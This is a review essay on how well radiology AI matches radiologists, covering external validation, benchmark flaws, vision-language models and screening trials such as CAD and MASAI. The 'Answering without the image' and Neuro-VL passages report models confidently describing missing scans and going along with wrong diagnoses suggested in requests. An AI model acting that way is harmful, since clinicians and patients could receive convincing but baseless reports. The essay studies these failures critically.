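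The evidence on scan quality is more convincing because it pools many patients. The AUROC was 0.88 on good scans and 0.78 on poor ones. Radiologists probably do worse on poor scans too. Age, ethnicity and similar patient characteristics shifted the AUROC by only about 0.02.

RBfracture, a commercial tool that looks for broken bones on X-rays of the limbs and pelvis, kept its accuracy at a fixed threshold in a study of three university hospitals. A 2025 conference poster by Van Der Zwart, Ruitenbeek and colleagues describes the methods. The developers trained the tool on images from more than 100 radiology departments, drawn from a collection of over 320,000 images. The researchers ran it without local adjustment on 500 consecutive patients at each hospital, in Copenhagen, Berlin and Rotterdam. An expert and a second reader independently marked every fracture, and a radiologist settled disagreements.

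AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.95 at the three hospitals. Overall sensitivity ranged from 80% to 86% and specificity from 93% to 96%, but sensitivity for wrists, hands and fingers was only 75% at one hospital, compared with 91% and 94% at the others.

### What separates the models that hold up

The prostate and fracture systems both learned from dozens of hospitals, but evidence that varied training data preserves accuracy elsewhere is mixed. Mashhaditafreshi and colleagues trained a DenseNet121 on CheXpert and NIH images together, and its average AUROC in Boston was 0.769. That was well above the 0.698 from NIH images alone but only slightly above the 0.761 from CheXpert alone. The models in *CheXternal* had learned mainly from one hospital and still performed well elsewhere. Varied training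 data probably helps most with thresholds, where the fracture tool did well and the networks trained on a single collection did worst.

A better predictor may be whether the model was trained to predict the same outcome that the external test measures. *Study Reveals Mixed Results with Deep Learning Model for Breast MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a model trained on 12,241 examinations to predict the risk category a radiologist would assign. In an internal test against those categories, its AUROC was 0.913. In an external test of which women had cancer, its AUROC was 0.767, compared with 0.913 for the radiologists. The model found 19 of the 21 cancers among 158 women and the radiologists found 20, so the gap came almost entirely from false alarms. The model correctly cleared about 75 of the 137 women without cancer, and the radiologists cleared 106.

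The mix of patients also affects accuracy, and internal test data can sometimes reveal the problem in advance. The NIH-trained DenseNet161 in Rafferty and colleagues' experiment had an AUROC of 0.938 on NIH patients aged 40 to 64, but 0.612 on those over 65. Older patients made up 12% of the NIH images and 63% of PadChest's, and the network's AUROC on PadChest was 0.723. Age alone cannot explain that low score, since two other designs trained on the same images scored about 0.89 on PadChest.

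Accuracy can fall as much when the reason for the scan changes as when the hospital changes. Siemens sells software that marks suspicious areas on prostate MRI. *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance* (Hall, presented in late 2026) tested it on 600 men and reports an AUROC of 0.832 for men who had never had a biopsy and 0.707 for men already under surveillance for prostate cancer. The three trials of PI-CAI-2B could not have detected this kind of drop, because the researchers excluded men with a previous cancer finding.

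## Do general-purpose models escape these objections?

Most of the classifiers described so far learned from labelled images, often from one hospital, and could report only the findings on a fixed list. Newer systems avoid some of these limits. A vision-language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 3 Pro, accepts images and text together and answers in text. Its developers trained it on a wide range of material, mostly from the internet, that included few hospital scans. Developers train a radiology foundation model on large numbers of medical images, often paired with radiologists' reports, and then adapt it to many tasks.

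### Training without a list of labels

CheXzero, a foundation model for chest X-rays, learned from image-report pairs by a method called contrastive learning, as Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Chest X-ray Diagnosis Models Across Multinational Datasets*, explain. One network turns each X-ray into a list of numbers, and another turns each report into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both networks until an X-ray's numbers are closer to those of its own report than to those of other reports. If *s*(*i*, *j*) measures how similar X-ray *i* is to report *j*, the penalty for X-ray *i* in a batch is usually a version of:

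−log( exp(*s*(*i*, *i*)) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*s*(*i*, *j*)) )

The penalty is near zero when the X-ray matches its own report far better than any other. After training, a user can check a new X-ray for pneumonia by comparing it with the phrases "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" to see which is closer. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because nobody had to label any images for that finding.

### Why the old objections might not apply

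General-purpose models seem to avoid several of the problems in the previous sections. A general-purpose model did not learn mainly from one hospital's scans, so it is unlikely to have learned which hospital has more pneumonia, and private scans from any hospital can serve as an external test. It can also name a broken rib even if no developer listed that as a finding to detect.

These models can also use the patient's history and previous scans, which earlier classifiers could not. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, one such model for brain scans. It correctly answered 87.5% of questions about what had changed between two scans of the same patient, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4.

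Some comparisons with radiologists are also favourable. ReachMD summarises a study in which seven chest radiologists judged 88.4% of AI-generated X-ray reports acceptable, against 89.2% of reports by radiologists. The AI did less well when the judges applied a stricter standard.

The boldest claim is in *ReXVQA*, where Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that MedGemma, Google's medical vision-language model, outscored human readers on multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They call this the first time AI had consistently surpassed expert human evaluation in reading chest X-rays.

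### How a report becomes a multiple-choice question

ReXVQA has about 696,000 questions on 160,000 chest X-ray examinations from four American health systems. Pal and colleagues made the questions from the written reports, without using the images:

1. They used GPT-4o to turn each report into bullet points.
2. They used GPT-4o again to turn the bullet points into questions, each with four options, a correct answer and an explanation.
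3. Software discarded questions with a faulty format and questions too similar to others.
4. Radiologists reviewed samples, and the researchers revised their instructions to GPT-4o.

In an early sample of 120 questions, 10.8% had more than one correct answer and 3.3% mentioned findings that were not in the report. After the revisions, a study of 300 questions found only two errors, and a separate check of 200 questions against the X-rays found one mismatch.

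MedGemma scored 83.2% on the 41,007 questions of the private test set. Pal and colleagues then gave 200 randomly chosen cases to three human readers. On these, MedGemma scored 83.8%, and the readers scored 77.3%, 69.7% and 65.7%. The readers were residents, doctors still training in radiology, although parts of the paper call them radiologists. The percentages fit 198 scored questions, so MedGemma beat the best resident by 13 questions, which is near the limit of what chance could produce. Its leads over the other two are too large to be due to chance.

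A bigger problem is that some questions may be answerable without the X-ray. An invented example:

> What best explains the change at the left lung base?
> (A) Mild scarring (B) Large tumour (C) Collapse of the whole lobe (D) Tension pneumothorax

The question's wording shows that the left lung base is abnormal. A tension pneumothorax is an emergency, so a radiologist would be unlikely to call it a "change". Mild scarring is also the most common of the four options, so A is a good guess for someone who has never seen the image.

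The answer options may also differ in subtler ways, such as length or phrasing, because the correct one comes from a real report and GPT-4o invented the other three. As with report-derived labels, a held-out test would not reveal whether a model had learned these differences.

Pal and colleagues' results contain a hint of this. Phi-3.5, a general-purpose model, scored 36.4% on questions about which findings were present, where guessing would give 25%, and 79.5% on questions about which findings were absent. A model that is poor at detecting findings would probably not do so well on their absence unless the wording helped.

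### Answering without the image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model can answer questions about X-rays from the wording alone. They trained a small language model that cannot process images, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, on 100,000 ReXVQA questions without the X-rays. On the held-out test questions, it outscored all the frontier vision-language models they compared it with and beat the average human reader by more than 10%.

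This resembles the success of the hospital-only rule in Zech and colleagues' study. The result shows that a model can beat the human readers on this test without using an X-ray, so beating them is not evidence of radiologist-level skill. It doesn't show that MedGemma ignored the images.

Asadi and colleagues also tested four general-purpose models on six existing benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. The table gives results for three of the models on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with many kinds of images. I calculated the second and third columns from the paper's counts.

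| Model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Share kept | Accuracy with images on the 514 "clean" questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 52.3% |

The share of accuracy that models keep without images overstates how much they depend on wording, because it includes lucky guesses. These questions have five options, so random guessing would score 20%. The effect is larger on VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark of yes-or-no questions, where a model that scored 75% with images would keep two thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random. Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the three models with images, also gained the most from them, roughly doubling its accuracy. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images.

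To get the last column, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 514 of the 2,000. This procedure is harsh, because even if the models had guessed at random, at least one would have been right on about 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the questions. The remaining questions are probably also harder than average, since they include those whose wording points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend the cleaned set only for comparing the models used to make it. On two of the three benchmarks they cleaned, the ranking of the models changed.

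Developers often check for this problem by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse in most question categories when Asadi and colleagues told it the image was missing than when they left the image out without comment. The usual check therefore probably underestimates how well a model can do on a benchmark without the images. Naming the benchmark in the instructions raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that some of the benchmark's material was in the model's training data.

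In *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of real patient cases, a multiple-choice answer passes only if the option is correct and an expert who has reviewed the model's reasoning finds that it read the image properly. This is stricter than counting correct options, but it takes much more of an expert's time.

The same behaviour could harm patients if an image failed to upload in a hospital's software and staff received a convincing report anyway. Asadi and colleagues sent models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about images that were not attached, such as a request to interpret a chest X-ray. On average, the models described the missing image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When asked repeatedly for a diagnosis from a missing scan, Gemini 3 Pro named a disease more often than it called the scan normal or noticed that there was no scan. The models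 noticed the missing image more often in their public chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces that software developers use.

### Radiology's Last Exam

The wording of a question cannot help a model much if every question is the same. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested models on 50 difficult cases, which two radiologists chose from those contributed by radiologists and trainees at several institutions. A reverse image search found no public copies of the images. With each image, the models received the same instruction to give the single most specific diagnosis, without answer options or patient history. An exact answer earned one point, and a partly correct answer earned half a point.

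In November 2025 the group tested a newer model on the same cases and reported the results in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

| Reader | Tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Four qualified radiologists (average) | 2025 | 83% |
| Four trainees (average) | 2025 | 45% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, programming interface, three runs | November 2025 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, web interface | November 2025 | 51% |
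| GPT-5 | 12 August 2025 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 August 2025 | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 4 August 2025 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 6 August 2025 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6 August 2025 | 1% |

The best score nearly doubled in about three months. The claim that Gemini 3.0 Pro had overtaken the trainees is less certain, because the trainees' reported average of 45% is inconsistent with their scores on each type of scan. Datta and colleagues report that the trainees scored 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, and an average cannot be lower than every score in it. Weighted by the number of cases, those scores average about 56%. The same calculation reproduces the overall scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost exactly. If 56% is the true average, Gemini 3.0 Pro was level with the trainees at best.

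The choice of cases favours the radiologists in one respect. Each case had to have a single clear diagnosis that an expert could reach from the image alone, so the test probably included few cases that most radiologists would fail to diagnose. Four radiologists are a small sample.

The second version, RadLE 2.0, appeared in mid-2026 with 200 cases and 16 models. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, it also scores confidence. A correct answer given with full confidence earns ten points, a wrong answer given with full confidence loses ten, and "I don't know" scores zero, so the maximum is 2,000 points.

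This scoring can reverse a ranking based on the number of correct diagnoses. Suppose one model answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 120 right. It scores (120 − 80) × 10 = 400. A second model answers 100 cases with full confidence, gets 90 right, and responds "I don't know" to the rest. It scores (90 − 10) × 10 = 800.

The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro led the models and nearly matched the radiologists. The remaining gap in mid-2026 was therefore mostly in deciding when not to answer. Developers have released stronger models since, so that gap may already be smaller.

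### General models against models trained on hospital scans

Performance on difficult cases does not show how a model would do on a hospital's ordinary scans. AZoLifeSciences' *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* describes a July 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* that tested performance on such scans. Researchers at Michigan Medicine, a university hospital system, trained a model called NeuroVFM on 566,915 brain and head examinations from two decades of routine care. They first hid parts of each scan and trained the model to predict an abstract description of the hidden parts, which requires neither labels nor reports. They then connected it to a language model that wrote the findings.

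For a week, the researchers ran the system on more than 1,100 new scans to see whether its reports would flag the urgent ones. It sorted 92.6% of the scans correctly, compared with 71.2% for a system based on GPT-5, but it missed the critical finding in 21 of the 155 patients who had one, about one in seven. These misses are more informative than the overall accuracy because, if those 155 cases were among roughly 1,100 scans, a program that called every scan non-urgent would have been right about 86% of the time.

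The test took place in the hospital system that supplied NeuroVFM's training scans, which probably helped it. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) suggests how large this advantage can be. It compares NeuroVFM with Neuro-JEPA, a similar model from New York University (NYU). Neuro-JEPA did better on scans from NYU and from Massachusetts General Hospital, which was new to both models, but its lead was much larger at NYU.

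The case for Neuro-VL, a later model from the Michigan group, is stronger because Zhao and colleagues tested it mostly on outside data. They trained it on nearly a million examinations and compared it with other models on 31,975 closed-ended questions covering recent Michigan scans and 24 public datasets from 21 countries. Neuro-VL was 15.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5.4 on average across 17 combinations of task and dataset.

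Some of that lead may come from the format of the questions. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5 models to write Neuro-VL's training questions from radiology reports, and many of the test questions also come from reports. The *Mirage* experiment showed how much a model can gain from familiarity with a question style. But this explanation is less likely for the public datasets whose answers come from experts' marks on the images.

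Text can also mislead a model that reads images well. Zhao and colleagues gave both models 320 brain scans that radiologists had reported as normal and varied only the wording of the request.

| Wording of the request | Neuro-VL reported no significant disease | GPT-5.4 reported no significant disease |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Assumed that a disease was present | 95.6% | 64.1% |
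| Assumed a disease and named its location | 97.3% | 51.4% |

On 246 scans with a known tumour or stroke, GPT-5.4 gave the right category 99.6% of the time when the request named the correct diagnosis and 44.5% when it named a wrong one. Neuro-VL fell from 95.1% to 90.2%, but it had an advantage because its training included examples of correcting a false assumption. Even so, doctors' requests often name a suspected disease, and a reader who simply agrees adds no information, so the result qualifies the argument that access to the patient's history makes general-purpose models safer.

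General-purpose models have also done badly on X-rays in other tests. AuntMinnie's *VLMs miss most lung nodules on chest x-rays* reports a study by Kobe University researchers, published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in August 2026. They tested six vision-language models on 247 chest X-rays without training them for the task. The models found from less than 1% to 27% of the lung nodules.

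*Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company Harrison.ai tested its own radiology model on mock versions of the British radiology fellowship examination. No general-purpose model or version of MedGemma passed any of the 16 papers, each of which had 25 abnormal X-rays. According to Seah, in *Domain Beats Generalist Where It Counts*, the company's model had a median score of 86.5 out of 125, against a pass mark of 73.2. The best general-purpose model, GPT-5.4, scored 44. Seah, who is Harrison.ai's chief medical and AI officer, concedes that the result is internal and that the company has not released the questions.

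Seah also cites an independent 2026 study in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, in which radiologists at Stanford and Mass General Brigham compared reports by four AI systems on 212 chest X-rays. They accepted up to 75.5% of the reports from Harrison.Rad 1, the company's earlier model, and between 16% and 57% of those from the other three. This supports the case for specialised training, but it compares AI systems with each other. In a separate blind test, 113 radiologists rated 65.4% of Harrison.Rad 1's reports acceptable, compared with 79.6% of reports by radiologists.

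### Foundation models on chest X-rays from several countries

Specialised training does not guarantee that a model will work everywhere. Xu and colleagues compared five foundation models with three conventional classifiers on six public chest X-ray collections from the US, Spain, India and Vietnam, and on private images from four hospitals in China. The table gives the models' average AUROCs for the 11 findings that all eight could detect in the public collections, and for four findings in the Chinese images.

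| Model | Type | Public collections | Chinese hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAVL | Foundation model, 24 findings | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| MedKLIP | Foundation model, 24 findings | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| ResNet | Classifier | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| DenseNet | Classifier | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| CheXzero | Foundation model, any finding | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.77 |
| BioViL-T | Foundation model, any finding | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.72 |
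| PsPG | Foundation model, any finding | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.64 |
| X-Raydar | Classifier | 0.49 | 0.36 |

The two best models are foundation models trained on both image-report pairs and labels for specific findings. The three models that accept any finding, not just those on a fixed list, did worse than the ResNet and DenseNet classifiers on both sets of images. X-Raydar's score of 0.36 is well below chance, which may be due to a fault in how the model was run, not just poor generalisation.

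MAVL's results in China are good evidence that a foundation model can keep its accuracy at hospitals far from its training data, but they apply only to adults. All eight models were trained only on adults' X-rays, and Xu and colleagues also tested them on children with suspected pneumonia in Nanjing. For pneumonia, MAVL's AUROC was 0.95 in adults and 0.81 in children. CheXzero's was 0.79 in adults and 0.53 in children, which is little better than chance.

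## Have radiologist-level test results predicted results in the clinic?

A test result matters to a hospital mainly as a prediction of what will happen when its radiologists start using the software. Breast screening offers the best check on such predictions because researchers have studied two generations of software in use and know which women later developed cancer. The first generation did well in tests but brought no measurable improvement in American practice. The second has performed largely in line with its test results, although its effect on missed cancers is smaller and less certain.

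### Computer-aided detection: a forecast that failed

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is older software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram so that the radiologist can look at them again. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first such system, ImageChecker, in June 1998. In its announcement, the FDA (1998) cited the manufacturer's studies of more than 40,000 mammograms and stated that the device had raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88.

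That figure may have been calculated rather than observed. Burhenne and colleagues (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, collected 427 earlier mammograms from women whose cancers radiologists later found at screening. Panels of radiologists judged that 115 of these already warranted a recall, and the software marked the cancer in 89 of the 115, or 77%. According to the FDA's announcement, 20 of every 100 cancers were missed, about half of them through simple oversight. Catching 77% of those ten oversights would add 7.7 cancers to the 80 already found, for a total of almost 88. Such a calculation assumes that radiologists act on every correct mark.

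Burhenne and colleagues also found no significant rise in the recall rate when 14 radiologists began using the software (8.3% before, 7.6% after). The forecast was therefore that radiologists using the software would find more cancers without raising more false alarms.

False alarms rose when mammography centres installed computer-aided detection (CAD). NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) describes a study led by Joshua Fenton of 222,135 women screened at 43 American centres. At the seven centres that installed CAD, recalls rose by 32% and biopsies by 20%, and specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but few of the women screened with CAD had cancer, so that rise could easily be chance. Fenton's group estimated that each additional cancer diagnosis came with 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies.

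A larger study followed when most American centres were using CAD. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) compared 625,625 mammograms that 271 radiologists read with or without CAD between 2003 and 2009.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 495,818 | 129,807 |
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
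| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity of the 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience does not explain the result. The last row suggests that CAD made some radiologists worse, perhaps because they relaxed when the software marked nothing. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about that row because it comes from a subgroup. The study was also observational, and centres with and without CAD may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

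Lehman and colleagues explain the failure by noting that the early laboratory studies measured whether the software marked cancers on selected mammograms. Even on the most optimistic estimate, CAD would reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it.

Laboratory tests could have revealed this problem if they had measured how radiologists performed with the software. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women whose cancers had emerged after a normal screening result. With CAD, the radiologists flagged 42% of the cancer cases, up from 32%. They also recalled 24% of the cancer-free cases, up from 17%, and all 19 recalled more.

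CAD did better in England, where two people normally read each mammogram. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports a randomised trial of 31,057 women, most of whom had their mammograms read both by two readers and by one reader with CAD. Double reading found 199 of 227 cancers, and one reader with CAD found 198 but recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%). The trial tested CAD as a replacement for a second reader, whereas most American centres used it to assist a single reader.

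### MASAI: a randomised trial of modern AI

Modern mammography AI had stronger test results than CAD, including the reader studies in which it matched the average radiologist. Researchers also claimed that it could find interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) ran an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 consecutive Swedish women with interval cancers. One of the four researchers worked for ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the Transpara software.

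In a study of Norwegian screening data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the software's potential looked large. Version 1.7 gave its top risk score, 10, to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and to 45.0% of the interval cancers.

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested the same version in practice. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms that the software scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial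 tested radiologists working with AI. Public bodies and a cancer charity funded it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an early analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052). The table gives later results. Its detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports a 44% cut in reading work, and its group sizes come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

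| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether using AI would lead to more interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rise of up to 20%, so the upper end of the interval, an 18% rise, narrowly met their criterion. The result does not show that AI reduces interval cancers, and Gommers and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to do so, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2026).

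The gain in sensitivity (p = 0.031) also needs careful reading. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The rates above correspond to these approximate counts:

- With AI, 338 found at screening and 82 interval cancers: 338 / 420 = 80.5%.
- Without AI, 262 found at screening and 93 interval cancers: 262 / 355 = 73.8%.

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening than those without it, but only 11 fewer cancers emerged before the next screening (interval cancers). If the AI group had differed only in having 11 fewer interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 76.2% (262/344), compared with 73.8% without AI and the 80.5% it achieved. Most of the gain therefore comes from cancers that would not have surfaced before the next screening. Finding those early may save lives, but some of them might never have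 harmed the woman (overdiagnosis), and the trial's follow-up is too short to distinguish the benefit from the overdiagnosis. It is encouraging that sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and that the AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48), although the researchers present the second comparison only as a description.

Judging by MASAI, the retrospective results predicted the direction of the effect much better than its size. The software gave its top score to nearly half of the Norwegian interval cancers, but the best estimate is that the interval cancer rate in MASAI, a Swedish trial, fell by about an eighth. A high score prevents an interval cancer only if a radiologist then sees a reason to recall the patient.

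### PRAIM: a large observational study

The German PRAIM study was larger than MASAI but was not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. The two radiologists reading each examination chose independently whether to use the AI viewer, and the examination counted in the AI group if either did. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software.

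The software tagged examinations that it classified as clearly normal. It also had a "safety net" that prompted radiologists to reconsider, but only after they had judged an examination normal that the software classified as highly suspicious. Here too, the study measured how radiologists performed with AI.

Letting radiologists choose whether to use the AI viewer created a serious bias. Some used it for examinations tagged normal and switched to their old viewer for the rest, partly because the new one lacked a synchronised zoom. In response, Eisemann and colleagues changed their analysis plan to give most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given the pair of radiologists and the AI's tag.

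| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment raised the gain in cancers found from about 7% to 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and it changed the AI group's recall rate from higher than the comparison group's to lower. The AI group had more examinations tagged normal, which should have lowered its unadjusted recall rate. But radiologists who recall many women probably used the AI more often, which would have raised that rate, and the adjustment removed their influence.

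Eisemann and colleagues tested the method on a placebo comparison, where the true effect should be zero, and found a difference of 0.8%. That estimate is reassuringly close to zero, but its interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a sizeable bias could remain. Their main result depends on a statistical model in a way that MASAI's does not.

Most of the adjusted gain came from ductal carcinoma in situ, a cancer confined to the milk ducts that may never spread. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, was not significant. Lehman and colleagues found that CAD also detected more of these early cancers but no more invasive ones. PRAIM had no data on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, when Eisemann and colleagues published, so it could not show whether the higher detection rate meant that fewer cancers were missed.

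### Why accurate software may not help its user

CAD produced many false marks, but even software that outperforms most of its users may not improve their readings. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 radiologists chest X-rays from 324 Stanford patients, with or without AI predictions from the 2019 CheXpert model and with or without the patient's clinical history. The reference standard combined the opinions of five chest specialists.

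The AI's AUROC was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's output and the radiologist's own judgement would have reached 0.88. Yet showing radiologists the predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, and it slowed them by about 4%. Showing them the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%.

The radiologists used the AI's predictions, moving their own probability estimates about 18% closer to them. They did better when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent and worse when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

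Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes, using a model of how people combine evidence:

odds with AI = (odds without AI)^*d* × (likelihood ratio of the AI's output)^*b*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a given AI output is among patients with the disease than among those without it. A radiologist who combined the evidence perfectly would have *b* = *d* = 1. The radiologists had a *d* close to 1 and a smaller *b*, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its output as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

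An invented example shows how the second mistake can make a radiologist worse. The radiologist notices a faint shadow, puts the odds of disease at 0.5 (a probability of 33%) and orders follow-up only when the probability is above 50%. The AI's output is based on the same shadow, so it has a likelihood ratio of 6 on its own but only 1.2 for someone who has already taken the shadow into account.

| How the radiologist uses the AI | Odds | Probability | Follow-up? |
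|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0.5 | 33% | No |
| Combines the evidence correctly | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 | 38% | No |
| Treats it as independent evidence | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 75% | Yes |
| Treats it as independent, with *b* = 0.5 | 0.5 × √6 = 1.2 | 55% | Yes |

The last row combines both mistakes. The radiologist gives the AI less weight than its accuracy justifies but still overreacts, because they count the same shadow twice. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

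This experiment used past cases and a classifier from 2019, and the results might have differed if participants had used the tool for months instead of getting a short introduction. But other evidence points the same way. Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) received a recommendation in words instead of a probability, and they also gave the AI too little weight. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* found no significant improvement from AI assistance for junior or senior radiologists.

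Hospitals also cannot easily identify which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* analysed 140 radiologists from the same experiment. According to Agarwal and colleagues, neither the radiologists' characteristics nor their unaided accuracy predicted who benefited.

### CT and chest X-rays in use

Radiologists' use of AI can change with experience. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists in one American hospital system as it introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The data cover 117,063 CT scans. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged in the first year and 12% by the second. Some still rejected half, while others rejected almost none.

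The fall in rejections could mean that radiologists learned when the software was right, or that they stopped checking, and agreement alone is not enough to tell which. Over the whole period, radiologists accepted 84% of the flags. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues quote an average sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86% for such software. At that accuracy, about 45% of the scanned patients would need to have had a clot for 84% of the flags to be correct, which seems implausibly high. Either this product was more specific than average or radiologists accepted some false alarms.

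Scan volume rose by 16%, the time from order to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours, and death rates were roughly unchanged. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues have not yet estimated how much of this the software caused. They cite an earlier study by Schmuelling and colleagues at another hospital, which found that reporting was no faster nine months after installation.

Some studies described as "real-world" measure only what the software could add. Imaging Technology News' *Real-World Study* (2026) covers Aidoc's software for detecting brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital system, ran it on 3,856 CT scans. The software had higher sensitivity than the radiologists (84.6% against 71.8%) but a lower PPV (78.2% against 92.7%). It found 55 aneurysms that the radiologists had not reported, a potential 39% increase in detections.

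The radiologists never saw the AI's results, so the 39% holds only if they would have accepted all 55. The percentages imply that the reference standard contained about 196 aneurysms: 141 that radiologists reported and 55 that only the software found. Any aneurysm missed by both the radiologists and the software would be left out of that total, so both sensitivities are probably too high.

The newest chest X-ray evidence comes from Carebot, a Czech maker of medical AI. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports a study that the company's chief technology officer presented at a cancer conference. Software analysed 494,688 routine X-rays at 41 hospitals in Central and Eastern Europe. Radiologists and an external panel selected 4,288 for follow-up, and 209 of those patients had a previously undiagnosed cancer.

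The report describes no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of the 209 cancers the radiologists would have found without the software. Among first-time lung cancer patients, 44.1% had stage I to III disease, compared with 29.3% of patients whose cancer was already known or treated. That difference is poor evidence of earlier detection, because known cancers have had more time to spread.

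### Which forecasts came true

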